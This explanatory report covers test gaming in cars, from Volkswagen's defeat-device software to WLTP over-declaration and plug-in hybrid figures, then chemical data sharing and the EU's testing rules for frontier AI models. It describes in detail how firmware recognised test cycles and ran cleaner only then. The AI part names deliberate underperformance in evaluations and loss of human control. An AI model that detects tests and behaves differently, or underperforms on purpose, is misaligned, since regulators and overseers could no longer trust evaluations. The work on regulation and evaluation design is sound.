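Every way of cutting a diesel engine's NOx emissions has a drawback. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine (exhaust gas recirculation) lowers NOx but produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter. A NOx trap stores the gases for up to five minutes, then needs several seconds of fuel-rich running to clear, which wastes fuel. Injecting a urea solution (sold as AdBlue) into the exhaust works better but requires a tank that needs refilling. A manufacturer that could run these systems fully only during tests would avoid most of these drawbacks.

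Contag and colleagues reconstructed how Volkswagen did this. They studied the software of the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust cleaning, along with leaked technical documents from the car-tuning scene. Bosch, the supplier, wrote the code, and carmakers set its parameters for each model. In the documents, the test detector has the innocuous name "acoustic condition".

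When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges, which were so wide that almost any start would qualify. It then treated the car as under test. From the moment the car first passed a set speed, the software tracked the time elapsed and the distance covered. For each driving cycle, it stored two curves giving the shortest and longest distances a car on that cycle could have covered by each point in the trip. A car on the NEDC has gone about 3 km after ten minutes, so if a car had gone 8 km by then, the software ruled out the NEDC for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every stored cycle, it switched to the dirtier road settings.

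The switch could change how much fuel was injected and how much exhaust was recirculated, and later versions also changed other systems, including the particulate filter. According to a New York state complaint that the researchers cite, one motive was that Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in ordinary use, when the rules required 120,000, and recirculating more exhaust would have loaded it with more soot.

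The detector could safely mistake a real journey for a test, since the car would only run cleaner for a while, but missing a real test could expose the manufacturer. General Motors had taken advantage of the same difference in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time were done with the air conditioning off, so whenever it was on, the engine ran on a richer fuel mixture that exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

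Mistaking journeys for tests eventually caused Volkswagen trouble. In the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that parts began to fail in customers' cars around 2012. Its engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which the hardware was not built for. They reversed the logic, so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when the software detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because nobody turns it when a car is tested on rollers. A supervisor approved this in April 2013, and Volkswagen later installed it in cars already on the road, through an update that it described to customers and regulators as an improvement.

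Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the paired curves and ran it on 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of the software for an engine control unit. It finished analysing 924 and found the detector in 406, or 44 per cent. At least one test cycle was active in 333 of these, while the other 73 had curves that no journey could match. The detector could influence exhaust recirculation in at least 268 images, and the researchers confirmed this in 247. These are counts of software versions, not cars, and one car model may have had many versions. The search worked because the engineers had written the test cycles into the code as explicit curves, and a trained AI model would not contain these.

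The stored cycles also show how one manufacturer dealt with several regulators. Many software images matched only European cycles, while others matched American ones as well. The widest range was in the December 2014 software for the Volkswagen Passat, which had one profile loose enough to match ten known cycles. These included the NEDC, two Japanese cycles and the WLTP, which the EU did not introduce until almost three years later. Such a loose profile would also fit many ordinary journeys. The steering check helped tell these apart from tests, because the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second. California was already investigating Volkswagen when this version appeared.

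A manufacturer can also tune a car for a test without software that recognises the test cycle. In the software of a diesel Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found two sets of rules for clearing the NOx trap, which the documentation labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The first set could trigger cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, a period that ends well after the NEDC does. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer arguably fits the wording of that denial, but the researchers still considered the arrangement a defeat device.

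### Different rules, different engineering problems

The United States required carmakers to meet much stricter NOx standards in full from the 2007 model year. The limit for the cars in question was about 0.043 g/km, compared with 0.18 g/km for diesels under Europe's later Euro 5 rules. European governments focused on cutting CO2 instead, which favoured diesels because they burn less fuel. A diesel designed for Europe therefore had to be economical but only moderately clean. To be sold in America, the same engine needed far better exhaust treatment, which increases fuel use, takes up space or reduces durability.

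Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels in America but, by its own admission, could not design one that met the new emissions standard and attracted enough customers. In 2006 its engineers borrowed the idea of dual-mode software from its subsidiary Audi. One of them warned colleagues in an email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. Others objected later that year. The supervisor in charge told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

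Audi's larger 3.0-litre engine used AdBlue, and its software injected less of it on the road than in the test. Honest compliance was technically possible, but using more AdBlue would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing, all of which would have made the cars less attractive to buyers.

America's stricter rules gave Volkswagen a reason to cheat there, but they cannot be the whole explanation. European cars also had the device, despite a looser limit and an older, gentler test, and most of the firmware that Contag and colleagues examined looked for European test cycles.

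### Three cars on the roads of California

The ICCT awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to test diesel cars on American roads, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven along five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads.

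The first car, which had a NOx trap, emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit. The second, which used urea, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third also used urea and stayed at or below the limit on every kind of route except the hilly one, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. The team also drove the second car between Los Angeles and Seattle, nearly 4,000 km in all. It averaged six times the limit on that drive but complied on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

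High emissions on a mountain road prove little, as the third car shows, because the official cycle includes no comparable driving. The gap between the first two cars' road and laboratory results was suspicious. On rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 g/km over the official cycle, about half the limit or less. If anything, the cars should have been cleaner on the road, because those tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when exhaust cleaning works worst.

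The report of May 2014 did not accuse anyone, and it warned against generalising from three cars. The university later confirmed, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. For more than a year, CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran further tests and asked Volkswagen to explain the discrepancy revealed by the road tests, whose cause nobody outside the company could see. Volkswagen's managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and they offered technical excuses and supposed repairs until well into 2015.

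The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later California warned all manufacturers that it would test for defeat devices, and by November it had found evidence of one in the 3.0-litre engines, according to a letter from CARB (2015). The EPA says the American cases covered about 590,000 vehicles. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Kirill Levchenko, who helped analyse the firmware, concluded that dynamometer testing "is just not enough anymore".

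### What the law counts as a defeat device

Under both American and European law, a device can be a defeat device even if it doesn't recognise a test. US rules define an auxiliary emission control device as any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to adjust the exhaust cleaning. Modern engines have many of these for good reasons. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the cleaning less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The rules make exceptions if the official test substantially includes those conditions, or if the device is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, does no more than starting the engine requires, or applies only to emergency vehicles.

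The EU definition, in a 2007 regulation, uses nearly the same words. Its exceptions are also similar, but the one for protection is narrower. The device must be needed both to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely.

Neither definition covers the NEDC tolerances, because a well-charged battery or a set of special tyres does not sense or switch anything. The prohibition therefore did not apply to these tolerances, which were the largest source of misleading CO2 figures.

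American manufacturers must also describe and justify every auxiliary device in their application for approval, so the regulator does not have to prove what the engineers intended. CARB relied on this requirement in its letter on the 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen had neither described nor justified the device, so no valid certificate covered the cars. The EU introduced a comparable duty to document such strategies in 2016, after the scandal.

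### Exhaust cleaning that depended on the weather

European courts spent years on a less blatant practice. Some diesels recirculated exhaust gas fully only within a certain range of outside temperatures, called a thermal window, and cut back when it was colder or hotter. The NEDC laboratory was always between 20 and 30°C, so a car whose window covered that range always ran at its cleanest there. In the terms used for appliances, this is calibration to the tested conditions rather than detection, because the software does not check whether the car is being tested.

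Manufacturers said the windows protected the engine. Cold exhaust gas does leave deposits of soot and condensate that can clog the recirculation valve and cooler, and the law allows an exception for engine protection. But nearly every part of an engine lasts longer if it does less work, so a broad reading of the exception would have excused almost any reduction in exhaust cleaning.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that reading in December 2020, in a case that arose from a French criminal investigation into diesel software. It held that only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving can justify a defeat device. Preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up is not a sufficient reason, because gradual wear is a matter for maintenance.

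In July 2022 the Court applied this to thermal windows, in three Austrian cases about Volkswagen diesels. Exhaust recirculation in these cars worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had installed the software in the update that removed its original test detector, and the German authority had approved it. The Court found that temperatures below 15°C and roads above 1,000 metres are part of normal driving in the EU, so the window was a defeat device. A manufacturer could invoke engine protection only if no other technical solution had been available when the car was approved. Even a device that met this condition would be unlawful if it had to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

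## What did common test methods for vehicles and chemicals achieve, and where did they fail?

The EU replaced the NEDC, a laboratory test that carmakers had learned to exploit, with one developed with Japan, India and other countries. A shared test would save manufacturers from measuring the same car several times, and a more realistic one would be harder to game. The new test narrowed the gap between laboratory and road results for petrol and diesel cars, but it failed badly for plug-in hybrids. Manufacturers also exploited the changeover between tests. Common tests for chemicals are older and have worked better.

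Governments can agree to use the same test method, set the same limit or accept each other's results without agreeing to the other two. In the iPhone 12 dispute, France and Ireland had the same limit and standard but still disagreed about whose measurements counted. Some agreements go beyond mutual acceptance of results to mutual recognition, in which a country also accepts the foreign authority's approval.

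### Two UN agreements on vehicles

Under a UN agreement of 1958, countries write common vehicle regulations on matters such as headlamps, brakes and exhaust emissions. Each country chooses which regulations to apply, and must then recognise the type approvals that other countries grant under them. If a German authority approves a headlamp, Japan cannot demand a second test. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Australia belong to the agreement. The agreement works well only if every authority is equally careful, since a manufacturer can apply to whichever one it prefers.

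The United States never joined the first agreement. American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, so the government issues no safety approvals for other countries to recognise. A second agreement, concluded in 1998, allowed the US to take part, and China, Canada and India also joined it. Its members develop global technical regulations by consensus, but they do not have to recognise each other's approvals. A country that votes for a regulation must begin its own procedure for adopting it, but may then decide not to adopt it.

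### Designing a worldwide driving cycle

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) became a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement in March 2014. Its designers started from recordings of about 765,000 km of ordinary driving in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. They cut the recordings into idling periods and short trips between stops, then looked for a combination whose speeds and accelerations resembled those of the full set. The cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers about 23 km and reaches 131 km/h. The car stands still for about 13 per cent of the time, roughly half the share in the NEDC, so a stop-start system improves the test result less.

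The rules for preparing the car also became tighter. The ICCT's *Methods of converting the type-approval CO2 emission values of light vehicles*, a report for the Australian government, explains that all cars of one type used to share a single CO2 value, but each car now has its own, reflecting its tyres, aerodynamics and optional equipment. The laboratory tests up to three versions from a family of similar cars and calculates the other cars' values from the energy each would need to drive the test cycle. It also corrects the result for any change in the battery's charge, so a manufacturer no longer gains by starting with a full battery.

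The global regulation covers only the test method. Each government still sets its own CO2 limit and decides what happens to a manufacturer that exceeds it.

### Four phases, three phases or two cycles

Even the test method came to vary between countries. The WLTP cycle has four phases of increasing speed. China, the EU and the UK use all four, while Japan and New Zealand leave out the fastest. The EU also adjusts the result, measured at 23°C, to 14°C, a more typical European temperature. When the UN brought the WLTP into the 1958 agreement as Regulation 154, it kept these differences as regional options. A manufacturer that wants an approval valid in every participating country has to meet the strictest combination.

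The United States kept its own city and highway cycles, and regulators combine the results with weights of 55 per cent for city driving and 45 per cent for highway driving. A US law from the 1970s requires fuel economy tests for cars to give results comparable with those of the 1975 model year, which makes it hard to adopt a foreign cycle. Brazil, Canada, Mexico and South Korea use the American cycles too, while India and Chile still use the NEDC for CO2.

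Australia imports nearly all its cars, so it receives vehicles that foreign authorities have tested in each of these ways. Its CO2 targets for 2025 to 2029 use the NEDC, so the government asked the ICCT for formulas to convert WLTP and American results into NEDC equivalents. For the four-phase WLTP, the ICCT used data on European cars registered in 2020, which had both NEDC and WLTP values. It cleaned and condensed the data to 65,308 records, then fitted a separate straight line for each of five groups, such as diesel cars and petrol plug-in hybrids.

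Such a line is accurate on average but wrong for many individual models, since two cars with the same WLTP result may respond differently to gentler driving. Australia therefore still lets manufacturers run a physical NEDC test if they prefer. This is fair when the line gives a model too high a figure, but it also lets manufacturers use whichever figure is lower for each model.

The ICCT had to correct the European data before it could use them. In 2020, manufacturers declared WLTP emissions on average 4.8 per cent higher than those they had measured.

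### Low on the old test, high on the new

Manufacturers had a reason to declare too much CO2 when the EU moved from the NEDC test to the WLTP, even though a higher value makes a car less attractive and in many countries raises the tax on it. EU targets up to 2020 were in NEDC terms and later ones would be in WLTP terms. The law required the new targets to be of "comparable stringency", as Öko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP* explains, so the EU had to convert the old targets. For each manufacturer, it multiplied the 2020 NEDC target by the ratio of the average WLTP value to the average NEDC value of the manufacturer's cars sold that year, which meant that declaring higher WLTP values raised the later target.

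Suppose that a manufacturer's target is 95 g/km and that its cars emit exactly that on the NEDC and 114 g/km on the WLTP. The ratio of WLTP to NEDC values is 1.2, so the new target is 114 g/km. If the manufacturer declares WLTP values 5 per cent higher than those it measured, the target rises to almost 120 g/km. The next year it can declare the measured values and be nearly 6 g/km below its target without changing its cars. Manufacturers also gained from low NEDC results, which counted towards the 2020 target and raised the ratio.

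The advantage could have lasted much longer. The European Commission had proposed a 2025 target 15 per cent below the 2021 level. From the true starting point of 114 g/km, the manufacturer would have to reach 97 g/km. From the inflated starting point, it would have to reach only 102 g/km, a real cut of 11 per cent.

The Commission had foreseen part of the problem and provided a free simulation program, CO2MPAS, which calculated a car's NEDC value from data recorded during its WLTP test. The program needed 66 inputs. To discourage manufacturers from entering favorable ones, a Commission server randomly selected about one car in ten for a physical NEDC test. But manufacturers could skip the simulation and test the car physically under both protocols, preparing it differently each time.

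In July 2018 the EU's industry and climate commissioners sent evidence of this to the Austrian presidency of the EU and to leading members of the European Parliament, according to *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests* by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The group obtained the papers and quotes them in *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018). The Commission had found manufacturers starting WLTP tests with a depleted battery, so that the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. The stop-start system did not operate, and the cars changed gear in a way that kept engine speeds higher. The declared values also exceeded the measured ones by 4.5 per cent on average and by up to 13 per cent in individual cases.

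*EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reported that a Commission spokesman repeated the accusation in public and that manufacturers denied any trickery. The climate commissioner told the Financial Times, "We don't like all the tricks," according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*.

Later figures support the charge of over-declaration. Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*, compared declared with measured values in the approval documents of 166 vehicle families. The declared values were about 4 per cent higher on average, and 16 per cent higher in one case. The researchers, who work for the Commission, warned that the documents covered only eight manufacturers and two approval authorities. They also noticed that manufacturers had tested only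 the version that needs the most energy in 18 per cent of a larger set of 1,500 families. Every car in such a family receives that version's high value, which also raises the average.

Manufacturers have an innocent reason to declare slightly too much, because authorities later check cars from the production line and fail any that emit more than their declared value. But caution cannot explain the whole pattern. Under the NEDC, when a low figure was always an advantage, the rules allowed manufacturers to declare up to 4 per cent less than they had measured. Once a high figure became useful, they declared more than they had measured. In 2020 the excess also ranged from 1 to 11 per cent between manufacturers, which is hard to explain by a shared need for caution.

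Transport & Environment went further and suspected collusion, arguing that no company would volunteer for higher car taxes unless its rivals did the same. But each manufacturer's target depended on its own ratio, so each had a motive to inflate its results whatever the others did. The group also overestimated how far WLTP values exceeded NEDC ones. It found a gap of 36 per cent in data on 24 variants of five models, but Chatzipanagi and colleagues found an average gap of 25 per cent for diesels and 19 per cent for petrol cars among cars registered in 2018.

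The European Commission changed the rules in December 2018 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043*. Any technology that affects CO2 and is meant to work during a test, such as stop-start, had to be running in both tests. Cars with automatic gearboxes had to use the same driving mode in both, and laboratories had to correct every result for the battery's charge. If an authority could not confirm that an earlier test had met these conditions, the manufacturer had to repeat it under supervision. Manufacturers also had to report the measured WLTP values of all their 2020 cars alongside the declared ones.

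This last requirement mattered most because the EU used the measured values as the starting point for its targets from 2025 onwards. Manufacturers therefore no longer gained any lasting benefit from declaring values that were too high. The 2025 target was 93.6 g/km, whereas declared values would have put it at about 98 g/km. The fix was incomplete because manufacturers' targets for 2021 to 2024 still depended on the values they had declared.

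### How much closer is the new test to the road?

Transport & Environment had three WLTP-approved cars tested under both protocols, and its *Get Real testing campaign* concluded that the WLTP would probably do little to close the gap. Much better data now come from the fuel consumption meters that new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021. Each meter records all the fuel the car burns and the distance it covers over its lifetime. Garages and inspectors read the meters unless the owner objects, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. The latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans, according to the European Environment Agency. Because the meter counts every journey, a manufacturer cannot tune a car to this measurement by preparing it for a particular day.

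The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7 per cent more CO2 on the road than in the new WLTP test, and diesels 18.1 per cent more. The Commission concluded that the new test had roughly halved the gap, which had reached about 40 per cent by 2017 under the older NEDC test. It had expected a gap of about 16 per cent. If road emissions are 1.40 times the NEDC value and the WLTP value is 1.21 times the NEDC value, road emissions are 1.40 ÷ 1.21, or about 1.16, times the WLTP value.

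The first data set probably exaggerated the shortfall. It covered only 7 per cent of the year's new cars, most of them from a few manufacturers, and they were heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues used meter readings from about two fifths of the combustion cars registered in 2021 and found a gap of 18 per cent. The gap rose slightly, to 19 per cent, for cars registered in 2023, but that figure rests on 13 per cent of that year's cars. Drivers' fuel logs on the Spritmonitor website show a smaller gap, of 11 to 12 per cent, but the same upward trend.

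Under the NEDC the gap had widened by about two percentage points a year, so the new test has held up better than its predecessor. It has also done better than some experts predicted. A study for the British government's climate advisers, which Transport & Environment cites, had forecast a gap of 23 per cent in 2020 and 31 per cent in 2025.

The result for the climate is less encouraging. Díaz and colleagues calculate that the official emissions of new cars with a combustion engine, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent. Nearly all the real reduction in new-car emissions came from people buying electric cars.

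### The plug-in hybrid and its assumed driver

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. The laboratory tests it once starting with a full battery and once with an empty one. It then has to combine the two results, and for this it needs to know how far people drive on a charged battery. The WLTP assumes a share, called the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range:

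official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 with a charged battery + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 with an empty battery

The assumption has proved far too generous. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about three and a half times their official CO2 on the road, and those registered in 2023 about five times. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports a ratio of six for cars registered in 2024. These cars averaged 145 g/km on the road, against an official 24 g/km, while conventional cars averaged 169 g/km on the road.

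The 2023 plug-in hybrids emitted 138 g/km on the road against an official 28 g/km, largely because they ran on electricity less than the official figures assumed. *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*, a Particle.news summary of a Transport & Environment analysis, gives an official share of electric driving of about 84 per cent and a metered share of about 27 per cent. The engine also runs at times in electric mode, for instance on steep hills. *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as gasoline cars, research shows*, in The Brussels Times, gives 68 g/km for that mode, 8.5 times the official figure, which must therefore be 8 g/km.

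The official value of 28 g/km assumes that 84 per cent of driving is in electric mode, at 8 g/km, which implies 133 g/km for the other 16 per cent. Lowering only the electric share, to 27 per cent, raises the result to 99 g/km. Replacing 8 with 68 g/km in electric mode then raises it to 115. The last 23 g/km would come from driving on an empty battery, where the car must emit about 23 per cent more than in the laboratory, much like an ordinary petrol car. In this order, the assumed electric share accounts for about two thirds of the gap, but the contributions would change if the corrections came in another order, and the published figures cover slightly different groups of cars.

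Manufacturers did not need to tamper with a test to obtain these figures, because regulators wrote the formula and drivers decide whether to plug in. Many of the cars belong to companies that also pay for the petrol, so the driver saves nothing by charging. The formula rewards a larger battery whether or not anyone charges it, and manufacturers have responded to that incentive. Official emissions fell by about 15 per cent between the 2023 and 2024 cars, while emissions on the road rose by 5 per cent. In some cases the modern test, the WLTP, was more lenient than the older NEDC. In a small sample, Chatzipanagi and colleagues found that the WLTP tended to give a lower value to plug-in hybrids with an electric range above roughly 50 km.

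The ICCT estimates that plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2025 will emit about 100 million tonnes more CO2 over their lifetimes than the official figures show, assuming each car travels 240,000 km (electrive, *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids*). Manufacturers pay €95 per registered car for each gram by which their fleet exceeds its target, so a low official figure for plug-in hybrids reduces the number of fully electric cars they must sell.

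The EU lowered the assumed electric share for newly approved models in 2025 and planned a further cut for late 2026. In a letter of March 2026, carmakers and suppliers asked the Commission's president to stop the further cut and take a technology-neutral approach (*Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, 2026). On 28 November, one day before the new values were due to apply, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 values until 2030 "to maintain continuity and consistency" (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The freeze would cover models with an electric range of at least 80 km, and a committee of national representatives was due to vote on it on 8 December (LeRaffl, *Good on Paper*, 2026). Readings from fuel meters showed the error within a few years, but the Commission, which collects them, has proposed to keep using a figure they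 contradict.

International agreement can also be a reason for delay. The European Commission postponed its rules on electricity meters in fully electric cars until 2030, partly to align with UN Regulation 154.

### Is a test for comparing cars or for predicting consumption?

Carmakers respond to such figures by arguing that a laboratory test exists to compare cars under equal conditions. They say that nobody drives exactly like the test cycle, and that no single number could be right for both a commuter in Naples and a sales representative on the German motorway. The European Environment Agency says the WLTP should both represent real driving and "produce comparable results between vehicles".

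The gap between fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road varies by manufacturer. In the Commission's first data, the average gap for petrol cars ranged from 10 per cent for one manufacturer to 32 per cent for another. A car rated at 130 g/km with a gap of 32 per cent emits 172 g/km on the road, while one rated at 140 g/km with a gap of 10 per cent emits 154 g/km, so a buyer who trusted the label would pick the car that emits more. The carmakers would have a good case if the gap were uniform, because buyers would still choose the more economical car and governments could allow for the difference in their targets. Part of the variation must come from the customers, since some makes attract faster drivers or people who make shorter trips, and the Commission said that the differences needed further analysis.

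Official emissions figures are misleading for comparisons between types of car. With an official figure of 24 g/km, a plug-in hybrid appears several times cleaner than a conventional car, but on the road it is only 14 per cent cleaner. The EU also uses the official figures to decide whether manufacturers have met their climate targets, which requires accurate total emissions as well as a correct ranking.

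### What road tests did for nitrogen oxides

For nitrogen oxides (NOx), the EU instead required new car models from September 2017 to pass an additional test on public roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The drive takes 90 to 120 minutes and is divided about equally between town, country road and motorway. Traffic and the driver determine the speed at each moment, so the test has no fixed speed sequence of the kind that Volkswagen's software recognised.

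The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 mg/km. On the road, regulators at first allowed 2.1 times as much, to account for measurement error and give manufacturers time to adapt, and later reduced the allowance to 1.5 and then 1.1 times. Critics called the first allowance a licence to pollute, since it permitted 168 mg/km. That was still far less than diesels had been emitting. In 2014 the ICCT put the average road emissions of early cars under the 80 mg/km limit at about seven times that limit. Independent testers later found that most diesels approved under the road test stayed below 80 mg/km in normal driving. The road test was not the only cause, because the Volkswagen scandal and the court cases were also putting pressure on manufacturers. But it removed the main benefit of cheating, because a car that was clean only in the laboratory could no longer pass.

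The road test is also valid only within limits on temperature, altitude and how hard the driver accelerates, and a manufacturer could still calibrate a car to be clean inside those limits and dirtier beyond them. However, the permitted range is much wider than the NEDC's, running from −7 to 35°C at its widest, so it covers more of ordinary driving.

Regulators have not set a CO2 limit for the same drive because CO2 emissions depend directly on the fuel burned, and a car burns more on a hill, in a headwind or with an impatient driver. One road trip is therefore a poor measure of a car's average CO2, and the lifetime fuel meter is a better one. It is fair to require that a car never exceed a NOx limit, because a good exhaust-cleaning system can keep NOx low in almost any conditions.

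### Chemicals: common data, separate decisions

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical in several countries has to show each country's regulator what the substance does to rats, fish or soil bacteria. Repeating the studies for every regulator would cost a great deal and kill many more animals. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, every other member must accept the data for its own assessment. Countries outside the OECD can also join, and India, Brazil and South Africa have done so.

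The common method consists of more than 150 guidelines. Each sets out the details of one kind of study, such as how many animals to use, how long to expose them and which organs to examine. Good laboratory practice requires the laboratory to write a plan before the study starts, keep the raw data, record every departure from the plan and have staff who are not involved in the study check the work. These rules grew out of a fraud that American officials discovered in the 1970s. Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest testing laboratories in the United States, had invented or falsified results for many products. Three of its former managers were convicted in 1983.

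Each member country must also run a programme that inspects its laboratories and audits their studies, and teams from other countries evaluate these programmes. A regulator in Canada can rely on a study from Japan because it has reason to trust the Japanese inspectors. In this respect the system is stronger than European car testing under the NEDC, which had little outside checking.

The countries never agreed on limits or decisions, and this probably made the rest easier to accept. For example, the EU withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine in the early 2000s because it was turning up in groundwater above the European limit for any pesticide, 0.1 micrograms per litre. The United States continued to allow it and permits 3 micrograms per litre in drinking water, thirty times as much. The two reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about how much contamination to tolerate,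 which did not require different toxicity tests.

In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year after running costs. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many studies companies would otherwise have to repeat, which nobody can observe directly. But the system almost certainly saves money, since a single long-term animal study can cost more than a million euros.

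The system covers only safety studies that don't involve human patients, and only where a guideline exists. Writing a new guideline takes years, because laboratories in several countries must first show that they get the same results with it, so the agreed methods tend to lag behind the science. Regulators can still ask for further studies. Following good laboratory practice shows only that a laboratory kept to its study plan, and a well-documented study can still test for the wrong effect. Academic toxicologists made this complaint about bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. They said regulators gave too much weight to industry studies that followed the guidelines and too little to university research that reported harm at low doses with newer methods. Regulators answered that many of the university studies were small and hard to repeat.

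Inspections do not rule out fraud either. In 2019, former employees of a Hamburg laboratory accused it of falsifying results, even though it held an official certificate of good laboratory practice.

Chemicals are also an easier case than cars or phones. A company can choose a favourable laboratory or a less sensitive strain of rat, but a chemical cannot detect that it is being tested, and a molecule of atrazine is the same in every country. Results from one country are therefore evidence about the product sold in another. When a product's software can vary by country, a regulator who accepts foreign data must also establish that the foreign laboratory tested the version sold in the regulator's own country.

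## How do national tests of frontier AI models differ?

No country has agreed to accept another's test results for frontier AI models the way OECD members accept each other's toxicity studies. The EU, the United States, the UK and China differ over what to test for, who does the testing and what happens afterwards. Of the four, only China has published a numerical pass mark. The EU regulates how developers test but lets them decide what result is acceptable. American and British testing depends mainly on voluntary agreements.

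### The European Union: rules about method

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although the Act contains no such protocol. The article also requires the developer to attack the model deliberately to find its weaknesses.

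A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Developers can follow it or show by other means that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the leading Western developers signed, though Meta refused. The testing requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. Signatories must examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with large cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model.

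Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is accurate under the test conditions. Developers can support this by using large samples, repeating the test in different settings and keeping test questions out of the training data. An evaluation is externally valid if its result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other testers get consistent results with the same inputs and methods. Reproducibility alone is not enough, since Europe's old driving cycle was also reproducible.

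When eliciting a model's capabilities, developers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and give the model the tools it would have in ordinary use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Their testers should have the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its written reasoning and internal computations. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

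Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep the test questions out of later training.

The EU's rules let each developer define its own tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, rather than setting a maximum score. At least one tier must describe abilities the model does not yet have. The developer must justify the tiers, add a safety margin and hold the model back if it judges the risk unacceptable. Before the model goes on sale, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.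 The developer does not have to wait for approval, so the process is closer to self-certification than to type approval.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

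The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that the Office now expects the documents to be ready. Repeating the tests is harder than asking for documents because it takes specialists. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They warned that the Office would lose the best candidates to Britain if it followed ordinary EU hiring procedures.

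### The United States: voluntary tests, partly classified

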